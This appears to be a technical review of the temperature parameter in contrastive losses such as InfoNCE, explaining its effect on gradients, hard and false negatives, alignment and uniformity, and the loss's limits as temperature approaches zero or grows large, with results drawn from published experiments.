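# Temperature in contrastive losses: the limit as it approaches zero and its effect on similarity structure

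## Contrastive losses, similarity scores and the temperature

Contrastive learning trains a neural network to recognise which items belong together. The training data consist of matching pairs, such as two crops of the same photograph, or a photograph and its caption. The network turns each item into a list of numbers, and training adjusts the network so that matching items get similar lists and non-matching items get dissimilar ones. The contrastive loss is a formula that measures how well the network is doing this at each step. Most contrastive losses contain a number called the temperature, which sets how sharply the loss separates a good match from a slightly worse one. The temperature affects which pairs training concentrates on and what similarity scores the trained network produces.

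### Embeddings on a sphere

An item's embedding is the list of numbers that the network assigns to it. The list typically has a few hundred entries, which serve as the coordinates of a point in space, so a program can compare two items by comparing their points.

Contrastive training compares one item at a time, the anchor, with a set of candidates. One candidate, the positive, is the anchor's true partner, and the others are negatives. *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a dictionary lookup. The anchor is the query, the candidates are the keys, and the network succeeds when the query is closer to its own key than to any other.

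Negatives usually require no extra data collection. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, an image-only method that draws a batch of N images and makes two altered copies of each by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. When one copy is the anchor, the other copy of the same image is the positive and the remaining 2(N − 1) copies are the negatives, so a batch of 8,192 images gives each anchor 16,382 negatives. No one checks that these are unrelated to the anchor, so two photographs of different beagles count as negatives for each other, and training pushes their embeddings apart. A negative that already has a high similarity to the anchor is called a hard negative.

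Before comparing embeddings, most systems divide each one by its length, which places it on the unit sphere. The dot product of two such embeddings is the cosine of the angle between them. This is the similarity score, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

Scaling embeddings to length one matters for the temperature because, as Wang and Isola (2020) point out in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, a network without this constraint can make its comparisons arbitrarily sharp by making all its embeddings longer, and the temperature would then control very little. Chen and colleagues trained networks with and without the scaling, then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on top of it to recognise the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled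 photographs. The networks without scaling were better at the training task, picking the right partner about 92% of the time against 88% for the best scaled network, but their embeddings were worse, with the classifier reaching 57% accuracy against 64%. The unscaled runs used only two temperatures, 10 and 100, so the comparison is not exhaustive, but seven points is a large difference on this benchmark.

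### The InfoNCE loss

Write s₊ for the anchor's similarity to its positive, s₁ to s_M for its similarities to M negatives, and τ for the temperature. The standard contrastive loss, InfoNCE, is then, for one anchor,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau} + \sum_{k=1}^{M} e^{s_k/\tau}}$$

The formula first divides every similarity by τ. The exponential turns each result into a positive weight and gives a slightly higher similarity a considerably larger weight. The fraction is the positive's share of the total weight. It lies between 0 and 1 and acts as the probability that the network picks the right partner out of M + 1 candidates. Exponentiating scores and dividing each exponential by the sum of all of them is called the softmax. The negative logarithm turns the probability into a penalty, which is zero when the positive has all the weight and grows without bound as its share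 approaches zero.

Suppose the positive has similarity 0.8 and two negatives have similarities 0.6 and 0.1. At τ = 1 the three weights are 2.23, 1.82 and 1.11, the positive's share is 43%, and the loss is 0.84. At τ = 0.1 the weights become 2,981, 403 and 2.7. The share rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13, although the embeddings are the same.

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by the positive's weight gives an equivalent form that is often easier to work with:

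$$\mathcal{L} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k=1}^{M} e^{(s_k - s_+)/\tau}\Big)$$

The loss depends on similarities only through their differences. An anchor whose positive scores 0.9 and whose negatives all score 0.7 has the same loss as one whose positive scores 0.3 and whose negatives all score 0.1. The loss therefore directly measures how far the positive's similarity is above the negatives', not how high it is.

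The name InfoNCE comes from van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. Their score placed a learned matrix between the two vectors and used neither a temperature nor unit-length embeddings. The matrix could scale the scores to any size, so a separate temperature would have been redundant. Chen and colleagues called the version with unit-length embeddings and a temperature NT-Xent, for normalized temperature-scaled cross entropy. According to *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025), recent literature usually calls that version InfoNCE, though the paper also mistakenly puts a temperature into the 2018 formula. The usage continues in *The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026), which treats InfoNCE as the standard contrastive objective and unit-length embeddings as the practical convention.

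For images and text, one network embeds images and another embeds captions into the same space. The loss has two halves: an InfoNCE loss for each image over all the texts in the batch, and one for each text over all the images. The halves differ because a caption can be the best match for its image while that image is not the best match for the caption. *Contrastive Learning of Medical Visual Representations from Paired Images and Text* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) trained such a pair of networks on X-rays and their radiologists' reports, combining the two halves with an adjustable weight. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet, using the plain average of the two halves. The similarities form a square table with images as rows, captions as columns and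 the true pairs on the diagonal. The loss compares each diagonal entry with the other entries in its row and in its column, so it never compares an image with another image or a caption with another caption.

### Why the similarities need dividing

Similarities of unit-length embeddings lie between −1 and 1, and this range is too narrow for the softmax when there are many candidates. CLIP, for example, used batches of 32,768 pairs. Suppose an anchor in such a batch has similarity 1 to its positive and 0 to each of the 32,767 negatives, which is as good as one could reasonably want. Without temperature scaling, its loss is still about 9.4, compared with log 32,768 ≈ 10.4 for random guessing.

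| Temperature τ | Inverse temperature 1/τ | Probability given to the positive | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.008% | 9.4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.02% | 8.4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 40% | 0.9 |
| 0.07 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 100 | practically 100% | practically 0 |

Without temperature scaling (τ = 1), the loss for a nearly perfect anchor is only slightly lower than for a random guess. The positive has about 2.7 times the weight of any single negative, but there are 32,767 negatives. Even if every negative had similarity −1 to the anchor, the loss would fall only to 8.4. The whole batch can't reach that arrangement at once, because when every caption has the same embedding as its image, the average similarity between items of different pairs cannot fall noticeably below 0.

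It follows from the second form of the loss that if all M negatives have the same similarity, the positive gets half the total weight when its similarity exceeds theirs by τ × log M. For CLIP's batch, the required gap is 10.4 at τ = 1, which is impossible because similarities can differ by at most 2. The gap is 0.73 at τ = 0.07 and 0.10 at τ = 0.01. Real negatives vary in similarity, and a few close ones can outweigh thousands of distant ones, but the rule shows why larger batches need smaller temperatures to reach a given loss. Ranjan, Castillo and Chellappa had met the same problem by 2017 in face verification, where the candidates are the identities in the training set. They placed the embeddings on a sphere of larger radius, which has the same effect as a smaller temperature, and derived a minimum radius that grows with the logarithm of the number of identities.

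The early contrastive losses described in *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) stop pushing a non-matching pair apart once its distance exceeds a fixed margin. InfoNCE has no such cutoff. Its penalty shrinks gradually as the positive's lead in similarity over the negatives grows. The temperature sets how quickly the penalty shrinks and how the gradient is divided among the negatives.

### Fixed and learned temperatures

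Many papers and most code use the inverse temperature, β = 1/τ. It is also called the logit scale because programs multiply the similarities by it. A temperature of 0.01 is an inverse temperature of 100, so a low temperature is the same as a high logit scale.

Designers can fix τ by hand or let training adjust it along with the network's weights. The value that later work copied most often is 0.07, which Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2018) chose by trial in *Unsupervised Feature Learning via Non-Parametric Instance Discrimination*. They trained a network to distinguish ImageNet's roughly 1.2 million training images, treating each image as its own class. He and colleagues (2019) used the same value.

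Chen and colleagues compared temperatures of 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 on ImageNet. After 100 passes through the data, the linear classifier's accuracy was highest at 0.1 (64.4%) and lowest at 1 (58.0%). On CIFAR-10, a smaller collection of tiny images in ten classes, they tried 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and 0.5 did best once training had converged. The best temperature for the same method therefore differed by a factor of five between the two datasets, which is a reason for caution about reusing 0.07 in a different system.

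Radford and colleagues made the temperature a learned parameter instead of fixing it. Their code stores the logarithm of the inverse temperature, which keeps τ positive for any stored value. They started τ at the equivalent of 0.07, citing Wu and colleagues, and capped the inverse temperature at 100 because training became unstable without the cap. The learned τ tends to fall toward the corresponding lower bound of 0.01. ALIGN, a similar image-text model described in *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* (2021), started at τ = 1 with an effective batch of 16,384 and used the same temperature in both halves of the loss. At τ = 1 the loss can fall very little, so training could make real progress only by lowering the temperature.

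Scaling embeddings to length one stops the network from sharpening its comparisons by lengthening individual embeddings. A learned temperature τ partly restores this ability, through a single number that applies to every pair.

### Alignment and uniformity

Van den Oord and colleagues justified InfoNCE with information theory. Minimizing the loss raises a lower bound on the mutual information between the two items of a pair, which measures how much one item reveals about the other. Wang and Isola set this explanation aside because earlier experiments had found that tighter bounds often give worse embeddings. They instead described the loss geometrically, with two quantities that most later work on temperature also uses.

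Alignment measures how close the two members of a positive pair lie. With f(x) for the embedding of x, it is the average over positive pairs of their distance raised to a power α greater than zero:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\ \text{positive}}\ \lVert f(x) - f(y)\rVert^{\alpha}$$

For α = 2 on the unit sphere, this is 2 minus twice the average similarity of positive pairs. Lower values mean better alignment, and zero means that the two embeddings in every positive pair coincide.

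Uniformity measures how evenly the embeddings spread over the sphere. It takes pairs of items drawn independently from the data:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{uniform}} = \log\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y\ \text{independent}}\ e^{-t\lVert f(x)-f(y)\rVert^2}, \quad t > 0$$

The exponential is a Gaussian kernel, close to 1 for neighbouring points and close to 0 for distant ones. The measure is 0 if all embeddings collapse to one point and becomes more negative as they spread more evenly. Wang and Isola proved that only the uniform distribution reaches the minimum. Minimizing the average similarity instead would not guarantee an even spread, because any distribution whose mean is the centre of the sphere reaches that minimum, including one with half the points at each pole. Some later papers flip the sign when plotting uniformity, so that higher values mean a more even spread.

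Their main theorem connects these measures to InfoNCE. With τ fixed, the loss minus log M approaches the sum of two terms as the number of negatives M grows without limit. The first term falls as positive pairs move closer and is lowest when they coincide. The second falls as the embeddings spread out, and the perfectly even distribution minimizes it if the network can produce one. The error from using finitely many negatives shrinks in proportion to 1/√M. The two goals conflict for a finite set of images. Perfect alignment maps all altered copies of an image to a single point, which leaves only as many points as there are images, and finitely many points cannot form a perfectly even distribution.

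This theorem keeps τ fixed, so it does not describe what happens as the temperature approaches zero. In the many-negatives setting, Zaliaduonis and colleagues consider positives that scatter around their anchor according to a von Mises–Fisher distribution, the counterpart of the bell curve on a sphere. The loss then compares this distribution with a von Mises–Fisher model whose concentration is 1/τ. A low temperature therefore amounts to assuming that positives lie very close to their anchors.

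### Three limits at zero temperature

The phrase "the limit as the temperature approaches zero" covers three separate problems, with different answers.

The simplest case keeps the embeddings fixed and lets τ approach zero. Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, showed that the loss then behaves like max(s_max − s₊, 0)/τ, where s₊ is the similarity of the positive and s_max is that of the closest negative, so the other negatives have no effect. The loss goes to zero for an anchor that ranks its positive first and grows without bound for one that ranks a negative above it.

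One geometric question is what arrangement on the sphere the loss-minimizing embeddings approach as the temperature τ goes to zero. The loss is minimized separately at each value of τ, so the embeddings change with the temperature.

The joint optimum arises when training adjusts τ and the embeddings together. The gap is an anchor's similarity to its positive minus its similarity to its closest negative. Once every gap in the data is positive, lowering τ can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero without changing the embeddings, however narrow the gaps are. A network with a learned temperature can therefore reach a loss near zero with embeddings far from the arrangement that is best at a fixed small temperature.

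## How temperature divides the gradient among negatives

Each training step updates the network using the gradient of its loss, which measures how much the loss would change if a similarity rose slightly. In InfoNCE, the temperature determines how much of an anchor's gradient goes to each of its negatives and how strongly one anchor affects training compared with another.

### The gradients of InfoNCE

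For one anchor, the loss can take the form

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{s_+}{\tau} + \log Z, \qquad Z = e^{s_+/\tau} + \sum_{k=1}^{M} e^{s_k/\tau}$$

where Z is the total weight of all candidates. Write p_j = exp(s_j/τ)/Z for the probability that the softmax gives to negative j, and p₊ for the positive's probability. The derivatives are then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_j} = \frac{p_j}{\tau}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_+} = -\frac{1-p_+}{\tau}$$

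To reduce the loss, training lowers each negative similarity s_j with a push of size p_j/τ and raises the positive similarity s₊ with a pull of size (1 − p₊)/τ. The probabilities sum to 1, so 1 − p₊ is the sum of the p_j, and the pull on the positive equals the total push on the negatives. This holds at every temperature, because raising every similarity by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged.

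*Model-Aware Contrastive Learning* (2022) expresses the same result as a gradient on the anchor's embedding z. With z₊ and z_j for the embeddings of the positive and the negatives,

$$-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z} = \frac{1-p_+}{\tau}\Big(z_+ - \sum_{j=1}^{M} r_j z_j\Big), \qquad r_j = \frac{e^{s_j/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{M} e^{s_k/\tau}}$$

The anchor moves toward its positive and away from a weighted average of its negatives. The weight r_j is negative j's share of the push, and the shares sum to 1. The factor in front of the bracket is the size of the total push on the anchor.

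### The share of each negative

The positive does not appear in the formula for r_j, so the shares depend only on how the negatives compare with each other. The ratio between the shares of two negatives is exp(Δs/τ), where Δs is the difference in their similarity to the anchor. If one negative is 0.1 more similar to the anchor than another, its share is 1.1 times as large at τ = 1, 2.7 times as large at τ = 0.1 and about 22,000 times as large at τ = 0.01.

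Older losses lack this property. The triplet loss compares an anchor with one positive and one negative, and penalises the negative unless it is farther from the anchor than the positive by a fixed margin. *HALvest-Contrastive* (2024), a paper on matching texts by the same author, notes that this loss pushes every negative inside the margin equally, however close it is to the anchor.

Suppose an anchor has three negatives, with similarities 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1.

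| Temperature τ | Share of negative at 0.6 | Share of negative at 0.5 | Share of negative at 0.1 | Effective number of negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 36% | 24% | 2.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 27% | 0.5% | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | practically 100% | 0.005% | practically 0% | 1.0 |

The last column comes from the entropy H of the shares, which measures how evenly the negatives divide the push. H equals log M when all M negatives receive the same share and 0 when one negative receives the entire push. The exponential of H is the number of equally pushed negatives that would have the same entropy.

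Wang and Liu proved that this entropy always falls as τ falls, unless all the negatives have exactly the same similarity. The reason is easiest to see with the inverse temperature β = 1/τ. A small increase in β raises the share of every negative whose similarity is above the weighted average and lowers the share of every negative below it. The entropy changes at the rate

$$\frac{dH}{d\beta} = -\beta\,\mathrm{Var}_r(s)$$

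where the variance is that of the negatives' similarities, weighted by their shares. A variance cannot be negative, so the entropy can only fall as β rises.

Suppose a large batch has 32,767 negatives whose similarities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. The effective number of negatives is then about 20,000 at τ = 0.1, about 4,500 at τ = 0.05, and only a few at τ = 0.01.

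Another way to emphasise some negatives is to multiply their exponentials by a constant factor. *Improving Domain Generalization in Contrastive Learning using Adaptive Temperature Control* (2026) argues that such a factor would have a negligible effect compared with a change in temperature. The arithmetic partly supports this, because multiplying a negative's exponential by w is equivalent to raising its similarity by τ log w, which for a doubling is 0.07 at τ = 0.1 and 0.007 at τ = 0.01. But doubling the exponential still doubles the negative's weight relative to the other negatives, which matters when several are almost equally close to the anchor.

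### Anchors with large and small gradients

An anchor's total push is (1 − p₊)/τ, where 1 − p₊ is the probability that the softmax gives to the negatives. Lowering the temperature increases 1/τ, but it decreases 1 − p₊ if the positive is more similar to the anchor than every negative is. The same three negatives illustrate this for two anchors, one whose positive has similarity 0.8 and one whose positive has similarity 0.55, slightly below that of the closest negative.

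| Temperature τ | Total push, positive at 0.8 | Total push, positive at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 6.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.0000002 | 99 |

At τ = 1, the two anchors affect training almost equally. At τ = 0.01, the anchor with the wrong ranking has a gradient almost 500 million times as large as the other's.

With a single negative, the total push depends only on the gap g:

$$\frac{1}{\tau}\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{g/\tau}}$$

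When the positive is well behind the negative, the push is close to 1/τ. When it is ahead by a gap g of more than a few τ, the push is about exp(−g/τ)/τ, which shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 each time the gap grows by another τ. For a fixed positive gap, lowering the temperature first strengthens the push and then weakens it, with the maximum at τ ≈ 0.78g.

More negatives keep an anchor active at larger gaps. If all M negatives are as close as the closest one, the push is (1/τ) · M / (M + e^(gap/τ)). It falls to half its maximum when the gap reaches τ log M, where the positive gets half the total weight. With CLIP's 32,767 negatives and τ = 0.01, the push would be 60 at a gap of 0.10, 1.0 at 0.15 and 0.007 at 0.20.

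An anchor and a negative therefore influence training noticeably only if the anchor's gap exceeds τ log M by no more than a few τ and the negative lies within a few τ of the anchor's closest negative. A negative that is 4.6τ less similar than the closest one receives 1% as much gradient. That difference is 0.46 at τ = 0.1, which covers much of a typical batch, and 0.046 at τ = 0.01. As the temperature falls, both conditions tighten and fewer pairs influence training, while the factor 1/τ makes the remaining gradients larger. Each step then depends on a few pairs, some of which may be mislabelled.

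*Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* argues that the small gradients of well-matched anchors slow training, a problem it calls the vanishing gradient. In its example with one negative, the gradient at τ = 0.1 is close to zero for gaps between 0.8 and 1.4, although the gap could still grow to 2. The paper also describes the opposite problem at high temperatures. At τ = 1, an anchor with the largest possible gap still has about a quarter of the gradient of an anchor with no gap, so the loss keeps producing gradients for pairs that cannot improve.

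In a real batch, the gradient vanishes later than the example suggests. At τ = 0.1 and a gap of 0.8, the total gradient on the negatives is 0.003 with one negative and 0.8 with 255 equally close negatives, and real batches fall between the two. An anchor whose positive leads by 0.8 also may not need further training. The stronger concern is that a low temperature distributes the gradient unevenly over the anchors.

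Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Dual Temperature Helps Contrastive Learning Without Many Negative Samples*, tested that concern by giving each effect its own temperature. One temperature set how each anchor's push was divided among its negatives, and the other set the anchor's total push. They left out the factor 1/τ because it acts like a change in the learning rate. They trained a small network on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny images in 100 classes, with 256 negatives per anchor.

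| Temperature for the negatives' shares | Temperature for the anchor's total push | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 49.5% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 54.1% |
| 1 | 1 | 32.1% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 31.3% |

Pushing hardest on close negatives helped a great deal, but giving badly matched anchors more weight in training hurt. A single temperature cannot focus on close negatives without also weighting anchors this way. Zhang and colleagues also found that adding the uneven anchor weighting to BYOL and SimSiam, which use no negatives, lowered BYOL's accuracy by 4 points and SimSiam's by 13.

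The same experiments may explain why contrastive learning uses so many negatives. MoCo, the method of He and colleagues, keeps a queue of 65,536 earlier embeddings to serve as negatives. Zhang and colleagues used one queue to set each negative's share of an anchor's push and another to set the anchor's total push. For the shares, 64 negatives were enough, but the total push needed a very large queue. This fits the formula, since more negatives raise τ log M and keep more anchors active. Raising the temperature for the total push had a similar effect without the queue. However, the second version of MoCo, with its full queue, reached 53.3%, only 0.8 points below the version with two temperatures and no queue.

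### Tests of the weighting

Wang and Liu tested whether the unequal push on negatives matters. They replaced InfoNCE with a linear loss, which subtracts the positive's similarity and adds a constant times the sum of the negatives' similarities. Every negative then receives the same push, as under InfoNCE at very high temperature. They trained on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and measured the accuracy of a linear classifier on the frozen network.

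| Loss | ImageNet100 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear loss, all negatives | 48.09% | 74.83% | 39.31% |
| InfoNCE at τ = 0.3 | 75.10% | 83.27% | 56.44% |
| Linear loss, nearest negatives only | 74.31% | 84.84% | 55.71% |

The linear loss did much worse than InfoNCE on all three datasets. Restricting it to the nearest negatives (4,095 on ImageNet100, about 3.4% of the stored images) closed nearly all of the gap, even though it still pushed all of them away equally hard. InfoNCE's benefit in these experiments therefore came from pushing mainly on nearby negatives, and the exact exponential weighting mattered little.

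Cai, Frankle and colleagues (2020), in *Are all negatives created equal in contrastive instance discrimination?*, had reached a similar result with MoCo v2 on the full ImageNet. They sorted each anchor's negatives by similarity and trained on selected portions. Training on only the hardest 5% gave an accuracy within 0.7 points of training on all negatives. The next hardest 5% gave an accuracy 15 points lower, and the easiest 95% fell about 5 points short.

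Removing the hardest 0.1% of negatives raised accuracy from 64.8% to 66.3% at τ = 0.07, but only from 67.5% to 67.6% at τ = 0.2. Cai and colleagues traced the harm done by the hardest negatives to images of the same class as the anchor, known as false negatives. At τ = 0.07, removing only the same-class images among the hardest 0.1% raised accuracy to 66.4%, while removing only the others lowered it to 63.7%. A low temperature gives these false negatives a larger share of the repulsive gradient, which would explain why they did more damage at 0.07.

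The problem also affects image-text data, where several captions can correctly describe one photograph but only one is paired with it. *Multiplicity is an Inevitable and Inherent Challenge in Multimodal Learning* (2025) shows that InfoNCE pushes the photograph away from the other correct captions. Methods that select hard negatives often push it away even more strongly.

### Recent work on hard negatives

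Several recent image-text systems select hard negatives explicitly instead of relying on the temperature alone. *Breaking the Modality Barrier* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapts multimodal language models to produce embeddings. Training on only the easiest negatives in each batch quickly reduced the loss to almost zero and produced gradients orders of magnitude smaller than training on the hardest negatives.

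One method first removes probable false negatives, then applies the softmax to the positive and the eight hardest remaining negatives from a batch of 1,024. On MMEB, a benchmark of 36 datasets that measures how often the correct match ranks first, it scored 64.2 when it removed only negatives whose similarity exceeded the positive's by more than 0.1. Lowering the cutoff to 0.1 below the positive's similarity reduced the score to 55.3, because this also removed useful hard negatives. The number of negatives kept mattered much less, with scores between 63.2 and 64.2 for 4 to 64 negatives.

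In *LLaVE*, Lan, Niu and colleagues (2025) found that even a low temperature can leave hard negatives with similarities close to the positive's. They trained a similar model with InfoNCE at τ = 0.02. On eight datasets, the average difference in similarity between the positive and the five most similar negatives was only 0.02 to 0.09. They then multiplied each negative's exponential by exp(9s), where s is its similarity, and treated this factor as a constant when computing gradients.

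The factor makes the shares of the negatives proportional to exp(59s) instead of exp(50s), as if the temperature among the negatives were 0.017. It also increases their weight relative to the positive. A positive facing one negative at similarity 0.6 now needs a similarity of about 0.71, instead of 0.6, to receive half of the total weight, so anchors keep a substantial gradient until the gap between positive and negative is wider. The MMEB score rose from 64.0 to 65.1. Collecting negatives from several processors at once had raised it from 59.5 to 64.0 in the same experiments, so additional negatives contributed more than the new weighting.

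However, adding negatives can reduce the push on each one. If n negatives are equally similar to the anchor and one more is closer, the closer one receives half the push when its similarity exceeds theirs by τ log n. For n = 2,046, that gap is 0.76 at τ = 0.1 and 0.076 at τ = 0.01. Im, Madhwal and Gupta (2026) measured this dilution in *Concrete Jungle* while training a CLIP model further. They used a language model and an image generator to change one detail of each image-caption pair, then added the altered pair to the batch as a hard negative. The altered item received more than 32% of the push with batches of 256 original pairs, but less than 20% with 1,024. Using smaller batches to restore the larger share made the model worse overall.

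Im and colleagues instead added a margin to the scaled similarity of the altered item, which multiplies its weight by a constant. This increased the altered item's share of the push. With a margin that varied by example, the average score on tests of whether the model notices swapped or altered details rose only from 53.9 to 54.2, and the average on general image tasks fell from 41.0 to 40.8.

*When Softmax Fails at the Top* (Erol, Evren and colleagues, 2026) instead changes how the loss treats similarities close to 1. It starts from a known statistical interpretation of the softmax. If each candidate's score is its similarity plus random noise from a Gumbel distribution, and the temperature τ is the scale of that noise, then the softmax gives the probability that the positive has the highest score. Because the noise has the same scale at every similarity, a difference of 0.05 has the same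 effect anywhere in the range. At τ = 0.5, the loss pushes a negative at similarity 0.95 away 1.1 times as hard as one at 0.90, and the ratio is the same for negatives at 0.15 and 0.10.

Erol and colleagues argue that the softmax fits the hardest negatives badly, because similarity cannot exceed 1. They propose comparing negatives near that limit by their distance from 1. The negative at 0.95 is half as far from 1 as the one at 0.90, whereas those at 0.15 and 0.10 are almost equally far. When they fitted a mixture of the two rules to the similarities of trained networks, the best mixture gave the distance rule a weight of 0.33 to 0.50. On held-out data, it assigned the positive a probability 1.25 to 1.43 times as high as the softmax did.

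They then trained networks with a loss that moves toward the distance rule only for anchors whose closest negatives are near 1. On CIFAR-100, linear-classifier accuracy rose from 50.0% to 53.3% with a smaller network and from 51.2% to 56.0% with a larger one. Gains were 0.3 to 1.6 points on CIFAR-10, STL-10 and a low-resolution ImageNet, and a small network on Tiny ImageNet did not improve in linear accuracy. All the image experiments used τ = 0.5, so part of the gain may come from a sharper focus on hard negatives, which a lower temperature would also have provided.

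## What the loss becomes as the temperature approaches zero

InfoNCE is undefined at τ = 0 because its formula divides by τ, but for any fixed set of embeddings it has a limit as τ approaches zero. Training works at a small positive temperature but fails when done directly on that limit.

### The limit for fixed embeddings

The limit is easiest to see from the second form of the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k=1}^{M} e^{(s_k - s_+)/\tau}\Big)$$

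Each negative contributes one exponential. If the negative is less similar to the anchor than the positive is, the exponent is negative and the exponential shrinks to 0 as τ falls. If the two similarities are equal, the exponential is 1 at every temperature. If the negative is ahead, the exponential grows without bound. With s_max for the similarity of the closest negative and m for the number of negatives that tie with the positive for first place, the limit is

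$$\lim_{\tau\to 0}\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } s_+ > s_{\max} \\ \log(1+m) & \text{if } s_+ = s_{\max} \\ \infty & \text{if } s_+ < s_{\max} \end{cases}$$

The table shows the loss for three anchors that face the same negatives, with similarities 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1.

| Temperature τ | Loss, positive at 0.8 | Loss, positive at 0.6 | Loss, positive at 0.55 | τ × loss, positive at 0.55 |
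|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.26 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 1.18 | 0.118 |
| 0.01 | 0.000000002 | 0.693 | 5.01 | 0.0501 |
| 0.001 | practically 0 | 0.693 | 50.0 | 0.0500 |

When candidates tie for first place, the softmax divides the probability equally among them in the limit, so a positive tied with one negative has a loss of log 2 ≈ 0.693. *K-Means as the Zero-Temperature Limit of Normalized RBF Assignments* (2026) proves the same equal split for a softmax that assigns data points to cluster centres, and shows that the softmax approaches it exponentially fast in 1/τ. Different inputs rarely tie exactly, but duplicates do. If another pair in the batch has the same caption as an image, that image's loss cannot fall below log 2 at any temperature.

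### A triplet loss with margin zero

The last column of the table suggests multiplying the loss by τ. The sum inside the logarithm has M + 1 terms, and the largest is exp(max(s_max − s₊, 0)/τ). The whole sum is at least that term and at most M + 1 times it. Taking logarithms and multiplying by τ gives

$$\max(s_{\max}-s_+,\,0)\ \le\ \tau\mathcal{L}\ \le\ \max(s_{\max}-s_+,\,0) + \tau\log(M+1)$$

As τ goes to zero with M fixed, the two bounds converge to the same limit, which Wang and Liu derived and identified as a triplet loss with a margin of 0. For unit-length embeddings, s_max − s₊ is half the difference between the squared distances to the positive and to the closest negative. An anchor adds to the objective only if some negative is closer to it than its positive, and then only the closest negative affects the objective.

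*Asymptotic and Finite-Time Guarantees for Langevin-Based Temperature Annealing in InfoNCE* (2026) treats each candidate as a physical state whose energy is the negative of its similarity to the anchor. The loss multiplied by the temperature τ then has the form of a free energy, where τ sets the weight of the entropy term relative to the energy. As τ approaches zero, the entropy term disappears and only the lowest-energy states, which are the most similar candidates, matter.

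With a single negative, the scaled loss is τ log(1 + exp(z/τ)), where z = s₁ − s₊. It is a smooth version of max(z, 0) and differs from it by at most τ log 2, at z = 0, so it converges to max(z, 0) as τ → 0. *Learning from Failures* (2026) uses the same limit outside embedding learning, for policies trained to prefer successful actions to failed ones. There z includes a margin δ, so the limiting loss can be made zero only when the better action leads by at least δ. InfoNCE has no margin, so its limiting loss is zero when the positive leads by any amount.

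### The opposite limit

At very high temperatures the exponents are all close to zero, and a Taylor expansion gives

$$\mathcal{L} \approx \log(M+1) + \frac{1}{(M+1)\,\tau}\sum_{k=1}^{M}(s_k - s_+)$$

The constant term is the loss of random guessing. The other term is linear in the similarities, so the gradient is the same for every negative similarity, however close the negative is to the anchor. For unit-length embeddings, the approximation is already good at τ = 1. For example, an anchor with a similarity of 0.8 to its positive and 0.6 and 0.1 to its negatives has a loss of 0.84, and the approximation gives 0.80.

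This is the linear loss that performed poorly in Wang and Liu's experiments unless they restricted it to the nearest negatives. It also spread the embeddings much less evenly than InfoNCE. On CIFAR-10, the uniformity score (sign flipped, so higher means more even) was 3.60 for InfoNCE at τ = 0.3, 2.96 for InfoNCE at τ = 1, and 1.68 for the linear loss.

### Training on the zero-temperature objective

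Wang and Liu also trained a network directly on max(s_max − s₊, 0) and reported that it learned nothing useful. They gave no accuracy figures and did not describe the embeddings, so any explanation has to rely on the objective itself and on experience with other triplet losses.

The limiting objective is never negative, and a network that maps every input to the same point reaches its minimum of zero. All similarities are then 1, so no negative is more similar to the anchor than the positive is. InfoNCE penalises this collapse heavily, giving it the loss of random guessing, log(M + 1), at every temperature. But multiplying the loss by τ changes this penalty to τ log(M + 1), which goes to zero with the temperature.

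Training can also move easily toward collapse. If the network halves all the differences between similarities, the objective halves for every anchor that ranks a negative first and stays at zero for the others. Early in training, many anchors rank a negative first because each positive competes with thousands of negatives. *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (Mager, Nassar and Hansen, 2026) makes this argument for InfoNCE at low temperature. If the network cannot rank every positive first, the remaining loss is about (s_max − s₊)/τ per misranked anchor, and moving all similarities toward their mean reduces it without correcting any rankings.

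Work on triplet losses has repeatedly run into collapse. Xuan, Stylianou and colleagues (2020), in *Hard negative examples are hard, but useful*, trace it to two causes. One is that part of each update moves an embedding off the sphere, and scaling the embedding back to length one undoes that part. When two points nearly coincide, that part is almost the whole update. Along the sphere, the gradient of their similarity s has length √(1 − s²), which is 0.44 at s = 0.9 and only 0.14 at s = 0.99, so the closest negatives are the hardest to push away.

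The second cause is that training changes the network's weights, so it cannot move one embedding by itself. Nearby points tend to move together, so pulling an anchor toward its positive also pulls a very close negative along. Xuan and colleagues simulated this effect for a softmax loss with one negative and no temperature, and found that triplets with a very similar negative moved toward a state where all three embeddings coincide. They derived the same behaviour for the loss with a margin. They avoided the problem by dropping the pull on the positive whenever the negative was more similar to the anchor than the positive was, leaving only the push on the negative.

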